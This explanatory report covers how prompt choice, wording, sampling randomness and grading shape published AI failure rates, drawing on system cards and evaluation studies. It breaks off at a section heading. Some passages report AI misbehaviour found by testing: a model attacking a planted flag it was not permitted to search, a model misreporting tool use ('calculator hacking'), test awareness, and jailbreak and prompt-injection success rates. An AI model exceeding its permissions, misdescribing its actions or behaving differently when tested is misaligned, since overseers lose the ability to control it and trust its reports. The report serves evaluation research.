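# How the choice of prompts changes the failure rates reported for AI models

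## What a failure rate measures

A failure rate is the share of an AI model's responses to a stated set of prompts that count as failures under a stated grading rule. Developers publish failure rates when they release new models, and regulators and customers use them to judge how safe or reliable a model is. The rate depends on the prompts as well as the model, so the same model can fail on less than one percent of one set of prompts and more than a fifth of another.

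The models in this report are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A prompt is the text a model receives, such as a short question, a long conversation or an instruction to fix software. A test item is a prompt in a test, together with anything a grader needs to mark the reply, such as the correct answer. The grading rule determines which replies count as failures. For an arithmetic problem, the grader can compare the reply with the answer key. For a question whose answer might help someone make a poison, the grader has to judge whether the reply contains usable help. In automated evaluations, software grades the replies, and that software is often another language model. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI measurement bodies, describes such evaluations in a guide to good practice.

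*CAREBench* (2026) tests how models handle risks to children. Across seven models, failure rates ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4. The grader therefore marked GPT-5.4's replies to more than half of the test's prompts as unacceptable. This figure doesn't measure how often GPT-5.4 fails when children use it, which depends on what they type.

A failure rate's prompt population is the full set of prompts that the rate should describe, including how often each kind occurs. It might be the test itself, or all the messages that a chatbot receives in a month. The rate also depends on whether testers count prompts or responses. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, discusses a figure from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model: four harmful results on 328 prompts. The testers had drawn five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted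 prompts. Users receive responses, and readers cannot calculate from the published numbers what share of the responses failed.

### How the mix of prompts sets the overall rate

Suppose that every prompt in a population belongs to exactly one of several groups. Write r_g for the failure rate in group g, and w_g for that group's share of the prompts, so that the shares add up to 1. The overall failure rate is then

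r = Σ w_g r_g

that is, each group's rate multiplied by its share, summed over the groups. Take an invented model that fails on 0.2% of everyday prompts, 5% of sensitive ones (questions about medicines or weapons, say) and 40% of adversarial ones, which people write in order to make the model misbehave. The table gives its overall rate under three mixes.

| Mix | Everyday (fails 0.2%) | Sensitive (fails 5%) | Adversarial (fails 40%) | Overall failure rate |
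|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly everyday use | 98% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.33% |
| Equal shares | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | about 15% |
| Difficult test | 0% | 50% | 50% | 22.5% |

The model is the same in every row. The highest rate is nearly 70 times the lowest, and all of the difference comes from the shares.

A small group of prompts can have a large effect on the overall failure rate. In the first mix, adversarial prompts make up one prompt in a thousand but produce about 12% of the failures. If they replaced enough everyday prompts to make up 1% of the mix, the overall rate would roughly double, to 0.69%. The mix also determines which improvements change the overall rate. If the developer halved the failure rate on everyday prompts, the first rate would fall by almost a third, while the rate on the difficult test would stay at 22.5%. If two models fail on different groups of prompts, changing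 the mix can change which has the lower overall rate.

A reader who knows the failure rate for each group of prompts can calculate the overall rate for another population by using that population's shares, a step known as reweighting. The overall rate alone is not enough, because 22.5% on a half sensitive, half adversarial test could come from group rates of 5% and 40%, or from 22.5% in both, and those two models would perform very differently in ordinary use. Reweighting also assumes that each group has the same failure rate in both populations, which can be false if, for example, the test's adversarial prompts are more cleverly written than those from real users.

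### Wording, chance and grading

A reported rate can also change when the same requests are worded differently. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave five models 370 harmful requests, each in five forms: the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect or hypothetical question. GPT-4o-mini gave harmful help on 7.6% of the originals and 13.5% of the Chinese translations. DeepSeek-V3's rate fell from 18.9% on the originals to 6.8% on the indirect questions. No single form had the highest rate for every model. Depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of the requests got a safe reply in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other form.

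Harmless tasks show the same sensitivity. Karmakar and Chatterjee (*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, 2026) asked five small open models to classify news items and single sentences. Moving the instruction away from the text to be classified lowered every model's accuracy on both tests, by between 6 and 47 percentage points. The same move made little difference on two reasoning tests.

Strictly, a reworded prompt is a different prompt, so wording is part of the choice of prompts. Separating wording from the choice of requests is still useful, because a test can cover the right requests in the right proportions and yet word each one in only one way.

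Chance also affects the failure rate. A language model picks its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature zero, where the output should be fixed, details of the hardware and software can change it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents (models that work through a task with software tools) ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. The share of tasks an agent solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs. At temperature zero, one agent solved 19.8% of the tasks in its worst run and 25.2% in its best.

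Safety failures can be intermittent as well. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, ran each prompt 100 times on a small Google model and found failures in about 5.5% of responses at temperature zero and 7.6% at temperature 1.0. In a further experiment with four models, some prompts produced failures only after three safe responses. Zhou and colleagues repeated their original prompts five times at temperature zero, and the verdict never changed for both models they checked. The two studies used different models and prompts, which may explain the different results. Five repeats would also usually miss a failure that occurs once in fifty tries.

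A reported failure rate also depends on the instructions given to the grader. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' replies to 400 harmful requests and had a single language model grade them under twelve versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of replies graded harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3 and from 3.2% to 5.2% for GPT-4.1. Zhang had no human grades for comparison, so the experiment does not show which version was most accurate.

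*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) includes human labels. Eight graders marked the same 1,040 replies and produced failure rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. They all agreed on 928 of the replies, nearly all of them safe. The 112 replies on which they split contained 39 of the 48 failures identified by the human labels, so high overall agreement can hide a large disagreement about the failure rate. Moving the cutoff on a single grader's five-point scale from 3 to 5 lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.3%.

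Rates for particular kinds of failure can be even less reliable. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, sorted mistakes in mathematical reasoning by checking for one category after another. Changing only the order of the checks moved one category's share of the failures from 26.4% to 76.4%, although human and automated raters agreed closely on which answers were wrong.

These causes can be hard to tell apart. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked their models to reason before answering science questions, measured accuracy fell from between 71% and 90% to between 10% and 20%. Most of this drop came from a grading error, although it could be mistaken for an effect of wording. The scoring program looked for the answer letter only at the start of the reply or of its last line, and switching to a different scoring program removed most of the drop. Kaur concludes more generally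 that a harm rate describes the model together with the testing procedure, the scoring rule and the way the evaluators drew their sample, rather than the model alone.

### Sampling error and zero failures

Most tests contain a few hundred or a few thousand prompts, far fewer than the population they represent. Even if the evaluator draws them at random, the failure rate in the test will differ somewhat from the rate in the population. This difference is called sampling error, and its typical size is √(r(1−r)/n) for n independent prompts and a true rate r. With 400 sensitive prompts and a true rate of 5%, that is about 1.1 percentage points, so a measured rate between 3% and 7% would not be surprising.

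A larger test reduces this error but does not change the mix of prompts. A test of a million prompts, half sensitive and half adversarial, would measure the invented model's failure rate on that mix very precisely, at 22.5%, but its failure rate in everyday use would still be 0.33%.

When no test fails, the formula wrongly gives an error of zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1−p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. This is the upper limit on the true rate at 95% confidence, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing no failures would be below 5%. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in 1983, and Kaur applies it to AI tests. For zero failures in 520 prompts, the upper limit is 0.57%, or about one in 174. For zero in 2,100, it is 0.14%.

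The invented model fails on 0.2% of everyday prompts, so about 35% of the time it would pass a test of 520 such prompts without a failure. To bring the upper limit down to 0.2%, an evaluator would need roughly 1,500 prompts without a failure. A reported 0% therefore means little unless the reader knows how many tests were run. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that, without the number of tests or the rounding rule, a reported 0% may not even mean that no failures occurred.

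The rule has two conditions. First, the tests must be independent. But evaluators often write many prompts from the same template, and a model tends to pass or fail these together. Kaur calculates that with groups of ten related prompts and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, a sample carries about as much information as an independent sample half its size. Second, the limit applies only to the population from which the prompts came. A run without failures on everyday prompts sets no upper limit on the failure rate for adversarial prompts, which is 40% for the invented model.

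### From a rate to a single case

People usually consult a rate to learn about a particular case. Inferring the probability of an outcome for one member of a group from its frequency in the group is called direct inference. For example, if 5% of sensitive prompts produce failures, one would infer that a particular sensitive prompt has a 5% chance of producing a failure. But the prompt also belongs to many other groups, which may have different failure rates.

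Air travel gives a familiar version of the problem. What is the chance that a given flight crashes? According to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, there were 1.32 accidents per million flights in 2025. For turboprop aircraft the rate was 4.08, and for airlines registered in Africa 7.86. IATA's own member airlines had a rate of 0.72. A passenger on a turboprop flight with an African airline that belongs to IATA is in all of these groups at once, and each gives a different answer. (The "grading rule" matters here as well. IATA counts costly damage as an accident even when nobody is hurt, and only eight of the year's 51 accidents were fatal.)

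The probability assigned to a single case comes from the frequency in a group of cases, called the reference class. Choosing that group is the reference class problem, which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach named and John Venn had described in 1876. Narrowing the class to fit the case more closely soon leaves too little data for a stable rate. For turboprops in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, IATA reported no accidents in 2024 and four in 2025, a rate of 64.86 per million flights.

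Prompts raise the same difficulty. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents 115 sets of prompts, each labelled by the kind of harm it touches on and the kind of help it requests. Each set contains three versions of a task, in which the user's purpose is benign, ambiguous or malicious. The paper reports how often models stayed safe on all three. Among kinds of help, models stayed safe most often on requests for plans and procedures. Among kinds of harm, dangerous substances ranked near the bottom. A request for step-by-step instructions for clearing old pesticides out of a shed therefore belongs to the safest group by the help requested and to one of the least safe by subject. Similarly, the invented model's chance of failure on this prompt is 0.2% if the prompt counts as everyday and 5% if it counts as sensitive.

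Some evaluators want failure rates to be measured on difficult prompts, which expose more failures, while others want the prompts that people actually send. *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards institute NIST, separates performance on a test's fixed questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. Several philosophers of probability would instead use the most specific group of prompts about which enough is known.

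## The case for testing on difficult prompts

Challenging prompts are test prompts that evaluators choose because models tend to fail on them, often after an earlier model has done so. Models can fail on these prompts hundreds of times more often than in ordinary use. Evaluators use them because a test that models almost never fail shows little about how the models differ or where they go wrong.

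### When a test becomes too easy

A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so that chance could explain the small differences that remain. Suppose a model fails on 0.2% of the prompts in an easy test and its successor fails on 0.1%. The developer would have to test each model on about 12,000 independent prompts for the gap to be twice its typical sampling error. On a harder test where the two models fail on 20% and 10%, about 100 prompts each would be enough. The harder test has this advantage only if the new model improves by a similar proportion on both kinds of prompt.

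OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports published with its new models, contain several saturated tests. One of them, StrongReject, combines a forbidden request with a known jailbreak, a trick for getting a model to ignore its safety training. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the larger GPT-5 model replied safely to 99.5% to 99.9% of these prompts, depending on the category. The older o3 model had already reached 98.5% to 99.5%. OpenAI later replaced this test with simulated attackers who change their approach during a conversation, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

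Harder versions of a test can also separate models more clearly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes scores for five models on HealthBench, a set of health conversations in which graders score each reply against a list of criteria. On the full test, the models scored from 55.8 to 58.3 out of 100, a spread of 2.5 points. On HealthBench Hard, the same models scored from 31.5 to 36.6, about twice the spread.

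### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

For years OpenAI tested its models on a standard set of requests for content that its policies forbid, such as hateful text or advice on committing crimes. By the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, recent models had nearly perfect scores on this set. OpenAI wrote that the set "no longer provides a useful signal of incremental changes" and announced that it would soon stop publishing the results. It replaced the set with a harder one called the Production Benchmarks, which consists of longer conversations in several languages. A language model grades the final reply in each conversation, and the published score is the share of replies that do not break the relevant policy. A score of 0.80 therefore means that 20% of the replies failed.

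OpenAI's description of the new set has changed. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI called it a set of "conversations representative of production data", meaning data from real use, and said it was designed to be more challenging than the old set. A reader who noticed only the first phrase could have taken the failure rates as estimates of what ChatGPT's users encounter. By March 2026, in the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI was describing the conversations as "representative of challenging examples from production data". It said it had built the set around cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally, and warned that error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra carry the same description and warning.

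Difficult prompts can produce a much higher failure rate than ordinary ones. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model failed on 17.8% of the Production Benchmarks conversations about harassment. For a sample broadly representative of ordinary traffic, OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of the model's replies would break the harassment policy, a rate about 300 times lower. The higher rate helps developers who are looking for failures to study and fix. They would find about six harassment failures in ten thousand ordinary replies, and about as many in only 30 or so conversations from the harder Production Benchmarks set.

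The table shows failure rates for two categories, calculated from the scores in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). "Gore" covers graphic or gratuitous descriptions of injury, and "nonviolent illicit behavior" covers help with crimes such as fraud. Sol, Terra and Luna are versions of GPT-5.6, listed from the most capable to the cheapest.

| Model | Gore | Nonviolent illicit behavior |
|---|---|---|
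| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 20.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 12.3% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 20.0% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.2% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 40.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 0.7% |

The gore column shows a worsening in performance that a saturated test could have hidden. OpenAI named gore as the only category where the new models did not perform similarly to their predecessors. The harder set is also becoming saturated in places. No model in the table fails on more than 1.3% of the conversations about nonviolent crime, so this part of the test is no longer useful for ranking them.

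Small differences in the gore column mean little. All seven scores are multiples of 1/65, which suggests that the category contains only 65 conversations. If so, GPT-5.5 failed on 13 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. Terra's 26 failures and Luna's 27 are harder to explain by chance. GPT-5.5's own rate was 15.4%, or 10 failures out of 65, in the card OpenAI published three months earlier.

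Comparing figures across cards is also risky because the tests change. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August card for updated versions of Sol and Luna, reported gore failure rates of 23.5% for Sol and 13.5% for Luna. Luna's rate was less than a third of its July figure, but the August models were new versions, and OpenAI ran them at their lowest reasoning settings. The company also warned that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare scores from different cards.

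Difficult sets can collect grading errors as well as real failures, because evaluators who look for conversations in which models seem to fail also find acceptable replies that the grader wrongly marks as failures. GPT-5.5 at first appeared to fail on 13.2% of the conversations in the hate category. OpenAI found that requests to translate text containing disallowed content had caused the score, and its policies permit such translations. A grading error that affects one ordinary conversation in a thousand would barely change the failure rate in ordinary use, but it can dominate a small set built from apparent failures.

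### Failures that an ordinary sample misses

Some failures are too rare to find in an ordinary sample but serious enough to matter. Suppose a model gives someone usable instructions for a weapon once in every 10 million prompts. A chatbot that receives a billion prompts a day would do this about 100 times a day. Yet a test on 100,000 random prompts would have only a 1% chance of finding one of these failures. To have a 95% chance of seeing one, evaluators would need to sample about 30 million prompts.

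A test made of difficult prompts can find the same failure with far fewer prompts. Suppose a model fails on one prompt in 10 million overall, and all of these failures come from one kind of request, which makes up one prompt in 100,000. The model then fails on 1% of those requests, so a test of 300 of them would have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. However, evaluators have to know or guess which kind of request to test, which isn't necessary when they sample ordinary prompts.

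Even a well-aimed test usually contains far fewer prompts than a model will receive after release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a method for extrapolating from a small test to many more queries. They begin with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single reply to it will show the unwanted behavior. Researchers can measure this probability even if the behavior never appears in the test. A language model assigns a probability to every word it might write next, so they can calculate how likely it is to produce a particular harmful text. When the behavior has no fixed wording, they can sample many replies to the same query and count how many show the behavior.

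The method then uses only the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, because these determine the worst outcomes. It converts each probability p to −ln(−ln p) and plots the result against the logarithm of the share of test queries with a probability at least as high. For many distributions, the points at the upper end lie close to a straight line. Extending this line to a share of one in a million forecasts the highest elicitation probability among a million queries.

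An invented example shows how quickly the forecast can rise. Suppose that the riskiest of 1,000 test queries has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and the tenth riskiest has one of 0.001%. On the line through these two points, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by 0.6. The forecast for the riskiest query is then about 1.6% among 10,000 queries, 8% among 100,000 and 22% among a million. In the original test, even the riskiest query would usually have received a safe reply. (In practice the researchers fit the line to more than two points.)

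Jones and colleagues found that they could predict behaviors such as help with making dangerous chemicals for up to about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The method assumes that later queries resemble those in the test. If someone discovers a new jailbreak after the model's release, the riskiest queries may no longer follow the trend found in testing.

Another reason to test difficult prompts is that people who want to misuse a model try many approaches, keep the ones that work and may share them. A jailbreak that nobody used last month can therefore become common next month. To measure the risk of misuse, evaluators need the kinds of prompts a determined attacker would send, and past traffic may contain few of them.

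Some tests therefore measure what happens over several attempts. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reported a test by Gray Swan, a company that makes tools for attacking AI systems. The test used 1,810 selected prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads during a task, such as a web page. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one attack would succeed was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra. These figures apply to an attacker who keeps trying with carefully chosen attacks, so they are a poor guide to the risk from the average web page.

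### Tracking known weak points

Developers also need to know whether they have fixed known failures. OpenAI has a separate test for this, based on ChatGPT conversations that users flagged because an earlier model had made a factual error, often called a hallucination. The company removes identifying details from the conversations, generates new replies with the model under test and checks them for errors. The GPT-5.5 card describes the conversations as "especially hallucination-prone cases, not a representative slice of all production traffic".

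The measured improvement depends on whether evaluators count individual claims or whole responses. On the flagged conversations, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. GPT-5.5 tended to make more claims in each response, which gave it more chances to get something wrong. The 3% figure is more relevant to a user who relies on every statement in a reply.

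In the August card, OpenAI added two sets of prompts to this test, one from conversations that depend heavily on facts and one of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI found that Luna's factual error rate was more than 60% lower than the previous default model's on the medical, legal and financial questions, but only about 30% lower on the other two sets. Even among difficult prompts, the choice of set can double the apparent improvement. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported how often the new reply to a flagged conversation contained any error and how often it repeated the specific error the user had flagged. A model could stop repeating the flagged errors but make new ones, which only the first measure would count.

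A test can also target a weakness revealed by an incident. ExploitGym tests hacking ability by having models break into a target to obtain a "flag", a hidden piece of text. Its hardest problems had been central to an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Afterwards, OpenAI took some of these problems and placed a second, easier flag in the surrounding test system, which models did not have permission to search. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on this forbidden flag in 55.4% of runs at its maximum reasoning setting, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. The test used problems chosen to be extremely hard or impossible and ran without the protections used in normal service, so the 55.4% rate does not estimate how often Sol misbehaves in normal use. The results do show that Sol had the weakness and that Astra avoided it under the same conditions. OpenAI cautioned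 that a rate of zero on two planted targets provides limited evidence about other tasks.

### How selecting on past failures biases comparisons

Building a test from past failures can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 1,000 prompts, and the model has a 10% chance of failing on each. It will fail on about 100. If the evaluator saves those 100 prompts as a difficult test and runs the same model on them again, it will fail on only about 10, because its chance of failing on each is still 10%. The number of failures on these prompts has dropped by 90%, although the model has not changed.

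Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean. Its size depends on how consistent the failures are. If the model always failed on 100 of the prompts and never on the other 900, all 100 would fail again and the model would not appear to improve. Real tests can lie between these extremes, since some prompts make a model fail every time and others only occasionally. Suppose that 50 prompts always fail and the other 950 fail 5% of the time. The first run would produce about 98 failures, and rerunning only the failed prompts would produce about 52, an apparent improvement of nearly half.

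Evaluators can remove this effect by rerunning the old model on the selected prompts and comparing the new model with that second run. In the first example, an unchanged model would then fail about 10 times in each run. The same precaution matters for user-flagged hallucinations. Those conversations were selected because the original reply contained the flagged error, so any new reply that avoids it looks like progress. Rerunning the old model shows how much of that apparent progress would have occurred by chance.

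A second bias remains even after the old model is rerun, because the prompts represent only that model's weaknesses. Suppose that models A and B each fail consistently on 100 of 1,000 prompts, a failure rate of 10%, and that 20 of these prompts are the same for both. On a test built from A's failures, A fails every time and B fails on 20% of the prompts. On a test built from B's failures, the results are reversed. Rerunning both models on either test gives the same result.

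OpenAI's jailbreak tests show how large the resulting gap can be. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of prompts written by other AI models that had been told to jailbreak earlier GPT models. On the high-risk biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused to give unsafe help in 5.8% of cases, while Astra refused in 97.3%. OpenAI wrote that the earlier models' low scores were expected because the prompts were designed to defeat them. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that was not used to produce Astra's training data. This checks whether Astra had only learned to resist the attackers used in its training, but these prompts were also aimed at older models.

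A fairer comparison lets the attacker adapt to each model. OpenAI also ran such a test, in which simulated attackers read the model's answers and changed their strategy during the conversation. Astra again did better than earlier models, so the selection of prompts is unlikely to explain all of its improvement. Evaluators who use fixed prompts can reduce the bias by drawing them from the failures of several models, including the newest, or by having people write difficult prompts without checking which models fail on them.

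## The case for testing on the prompts people actually send

Difficult prompts help developers find failures, but users can't tell from the failure rate on those prompts how often they will see one. A school considering a chatbot for its pupils wants to know how it will respond to what they type. If the school expects 100,000 messages a year and the failure rate on such messages is 0.05%, it should expect about 50 bad replies. This calculation works only if the test prompts resemble the pupils' messages in kind and in proportion. On this view, evaluators should measure the failure rate on a representative sample of the prompts people send.

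*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same formula, multiplying the number of queries by a model's average failure rate over 90 equally weighted prompts. The result is a reliable forecast of failures only if users send those kinds of prompts equally often.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a rough estimate of copyright costs to show how much the frequency of prompts can matter. Its example is a hypothetical platform with about 1,000 daily users and 3.65 million queries a year. About 1% of queries are jailbreaks, about 1% of jailbreaks succeed in getting copyrighted material, and about one success in 1,000 leads to a payment, typically of around $30,000. The expected cost is roughly $10,000 a year. Leaving out the 1% jailbreak rate would raise the estimate to about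 $1 million.

Kaur lists three requirements for inferring how a model will behave in use from its test results. The test must resemble actual use, the sample must be large enough, and there must be evidence that the model has not merely learned to pass that particular test.

### How deployment simulation works

Developers want to know a model's failure rate before the public has used it. Deployment simulation estimates that rate by giving the new model conversations that people had with an older one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method in five steps in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which OpenAI published in June 2026.

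The researchers first draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the older model. For each message, they delete everything that came after it. They call the remaining text a prefix, and it can include many earlier exchanges.

The new model then writes the next reply to each prefix, under conditions as close as possible to the real product's. The researchers simulate only one reply because, in preliminary experiments, longer simulations did not noticeably improve the estimates.

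Next, an automated audit searches the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of failure, including ones nobody had thought to test for. For example, GPT-5.1 introduced a failure OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The researchers simulated that release only afterwards, but concluded that the audit would have revealed the problem in advance.

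In the fourth step, the researchers add any new kinds of failure to their list and freeze the grading instructions for each kind, so they can't change the definition of a failure after seeing the real results. In the main study, a language model graded the replies for 20 kinds of failure, from harassment to lying about tool use. The forecast is the share of simulated replies that fail.

Finally, after the release, the researchers grade the new model's real replies with the same instructions and compare the results with the forecast. For GPT-5.4, they used about 700,000 conversations from the second and third weeks after release. They also searched these conversations for new kinds of failure, assuming the search would find any kind that appeared at least ten times. A failure that occurs in 0.003% of replies would appear about 20 times in this sample, with about a 0.5% chance of appearing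 fewer than ten times.

Williams and colleagues write the forecast as r_c(X → Y), the share of replies with a failure of kind c when the new model X responds to prefixes from conversations with the older model Y. The failure rate after X's release is r_c(X). For example, OpenAI used conversations with GPT-5.5 to forecast in its GPT-5.6 card that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy, so r_harassment(Sol → GPT-5.5) = 0.0086%.

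After the release, the researchers can also calculate r_c(X → X), by having the new model answer prefixes from its own conversations. This lets them split the forecast's error into two parts:

r_c(X → Y) / r_c(X) = [r_c(X → Y) / r_c(X → X)] × [r_c(X → X) / r_c(X)]

The first ratio on the right compares the same model on old and new conversations, so it measures the effect of changes in use. The second compares simulated replies with real ones on the same model's traffic. It differs from 1 if, for instance, the simulated web search works differently from the real one.

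Forecasts from different simulation pipelines are hard to compare. OpenAI's harassment forecast fell from 56 per 100,000 for GPT-5.5 to 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of that drop probably came from changes in the measurement or the traffic. When OpenAI ran both models through the newer pipeline, it found no significant difference in harassment.

A model is also less likely to recognize a test built from real conversations than one built from invented ones, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would in use. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations came from tests, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For traditional tests, it did so 98.9% to 100% of the time, depending on the test.

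### Which conversations count as use

The main study covered ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5-series Thinking models, from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's service for large organizations, and the API, through which other companies build the models into their own products. It also left out the coding agent Codex, OpenAI employees' conversations, and Temporary Chats, which don't appear in the user's history. It excluded conversations with file attachments because of technical limits.

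The study's "production" rate therefore covers only some of OpenAI's users and uses. It may be a poor guide for a law firm that uploads contracts or a company that runs automated tasks through the API. People may also choose Temporary Chats for questions they wouldn't ask elsewhere.

In a separate experiment, Williams and colleagues simulated about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. A coding agent can change files and contact outside services, so an unreleased model could have done damage if it had repeated these tasks on live systems. The researchers instead had another language model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. OpenAI later simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks for GPT-6 Astra. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI cautioned that results from internal traffic do not directly measure safety in outside use, because internal and outside traffic differ.

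The choice of what to count also affects the rate. If evaluators draw messages at random, a conversation with 50 messages has 50 times the weight of one with a single message. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI drew conversations at random and replaced the last reply in each, which gives long and short conversations equal weight. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI counted the model's replies before other safeguards could block any of them, so it expected users to see fewer failures than its forecasts implied.

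### Correcting an unrepresentative sample

Most evaluators have no access to a company's conversations with users, but they can reweight a test's results if they know roughly how common each group of prompts is in actual use.

Yu and colleagues weighted benchmark results by actual use for Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024. On a safety benchmark, the model refused 80.6% of requests for sexual content and 84.8% of those involving violence or extremism. If every reply that was not a refusal counts as a failure, the failure rates are 19.4% and 15.2%. The researchers estimated use from WildChat, a public collection of about a million chatbot conversations, in which sexual content made up 5.93% of messages and violence or extremism 0.79%. Weighting by these shares gives estimated failures on about 1.15% of all messages for sexual content and 0.12% for violence or extremism, a roughly tenfold difference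 even though the benchmark rates were similar.

Reweighting test results by topic alone can still give a misleading failure rate if the test's prompts are harder than users' prompts. GPT-5.5's failure rate on OpenAI's difficult harassment conversations was about 300 times its estimated rate in ordinary use. For reweighting to produce that estimated rate, conversations as difficult as those in the test would have to make up about 0.3% of traffic. An evaluator who instead weighted the test result by the share of all conversations that touch on harassment could get a rate that was far too high.

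Importance weights apply the same idea to individual prompts. A prompt's weight is p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is how often prompt x occurs in use and q(x) is how often it occurs in the test. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed prompts divided by the number of prompts in the test. If every prompt in a group has the same weight, this is the same as reweighting by group.

Weighting each prompt individually can account for several features at once, such as topic, language and length. Nobody knows the exact probability of a particular conversation, so evaluators have to estimate the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in the test. They can do this by training a program to tell prompts from use apart from test prompts, using equal numbers of each. If the program gives a prompt an 80% chance of coming from use, its weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

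Evaluators who can choose their prompts may prefer stratified sampling, which means deciding in advance how many to draw from each group. They can include extra prompts from the difficult groups and correct for this afterwards. The invented model from earlier fails on 0.2% of everyday prompts, 5% of sensitive ones and 40% of adversarial ones. The table shows the expected results if an evaluator draws 6,000 everyday prompts and 2,000 from each of the other groups.

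| Group | Share of use | Share of test | Failures | Weight | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 98% | 60% | 12 | 1.633 | 19.6 |
| Sensitive | 1.9% | 20% | 100 | 0.095 | 9.5 |
| Adversarial | 0.1% | 20% | 800 | 0.005 | 4.0 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 912 | | 33.1 |

Applying the weights lowers the calculated failure rate from 912 in 10,000 (9.1%) to 33.1 in 10,000 (0.33%), the model's true rate in everyday use.

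A purely random sample of 10,000 prompts would have about the same typical error in the overall rate, 0.06 percentage points. But it would contain only about ten adversarial prompts, so the typical error in the adversarial failure rate would be about 15 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for a sample with 2,000 adversarial prompts. In this example, the evaluator learns much more about the difficult groups and still estimates the overall rate almost as precisely.

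But oversampling can go too far. If the evaluator had drawn only 100 everyday prompts out of 10,000, each would have a weight of 98. A single failure among them would add almost one percentage point to the estimate, about three times the true overall rate.

Williams and colleagues suggest estimating failures too rare for ordinary deployment simulation by oversampling and then correcting for the oversampling. Deployment simulation as tested was not reliable for failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a plain-language account of the study.

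Weighting can't correct for a group that is missing from the test, because it has no results to weight. Suppose long coding tasks make up a tenth of use and the invented model fails on 3% of them, while the other nine tenths have the same mix as before. The true overall rate is then 0.60%, but a test without long coding tasks would still give 0.33%. An evaluator who knew the size of the missing group but not its failure rate could say only that the overall rate was between about 0.3% and 10.3%. Adding more prompts from the other groups would not narrow that range much.

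In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) made predictions from WildChat instead of OpenAI's private conversations. WildChat contains few tasks in which a model works with tools over many steps. For the six kinds of failure most closely tied to such tasks, the prediction errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest.

### Changing use, private logs and hidden minorities

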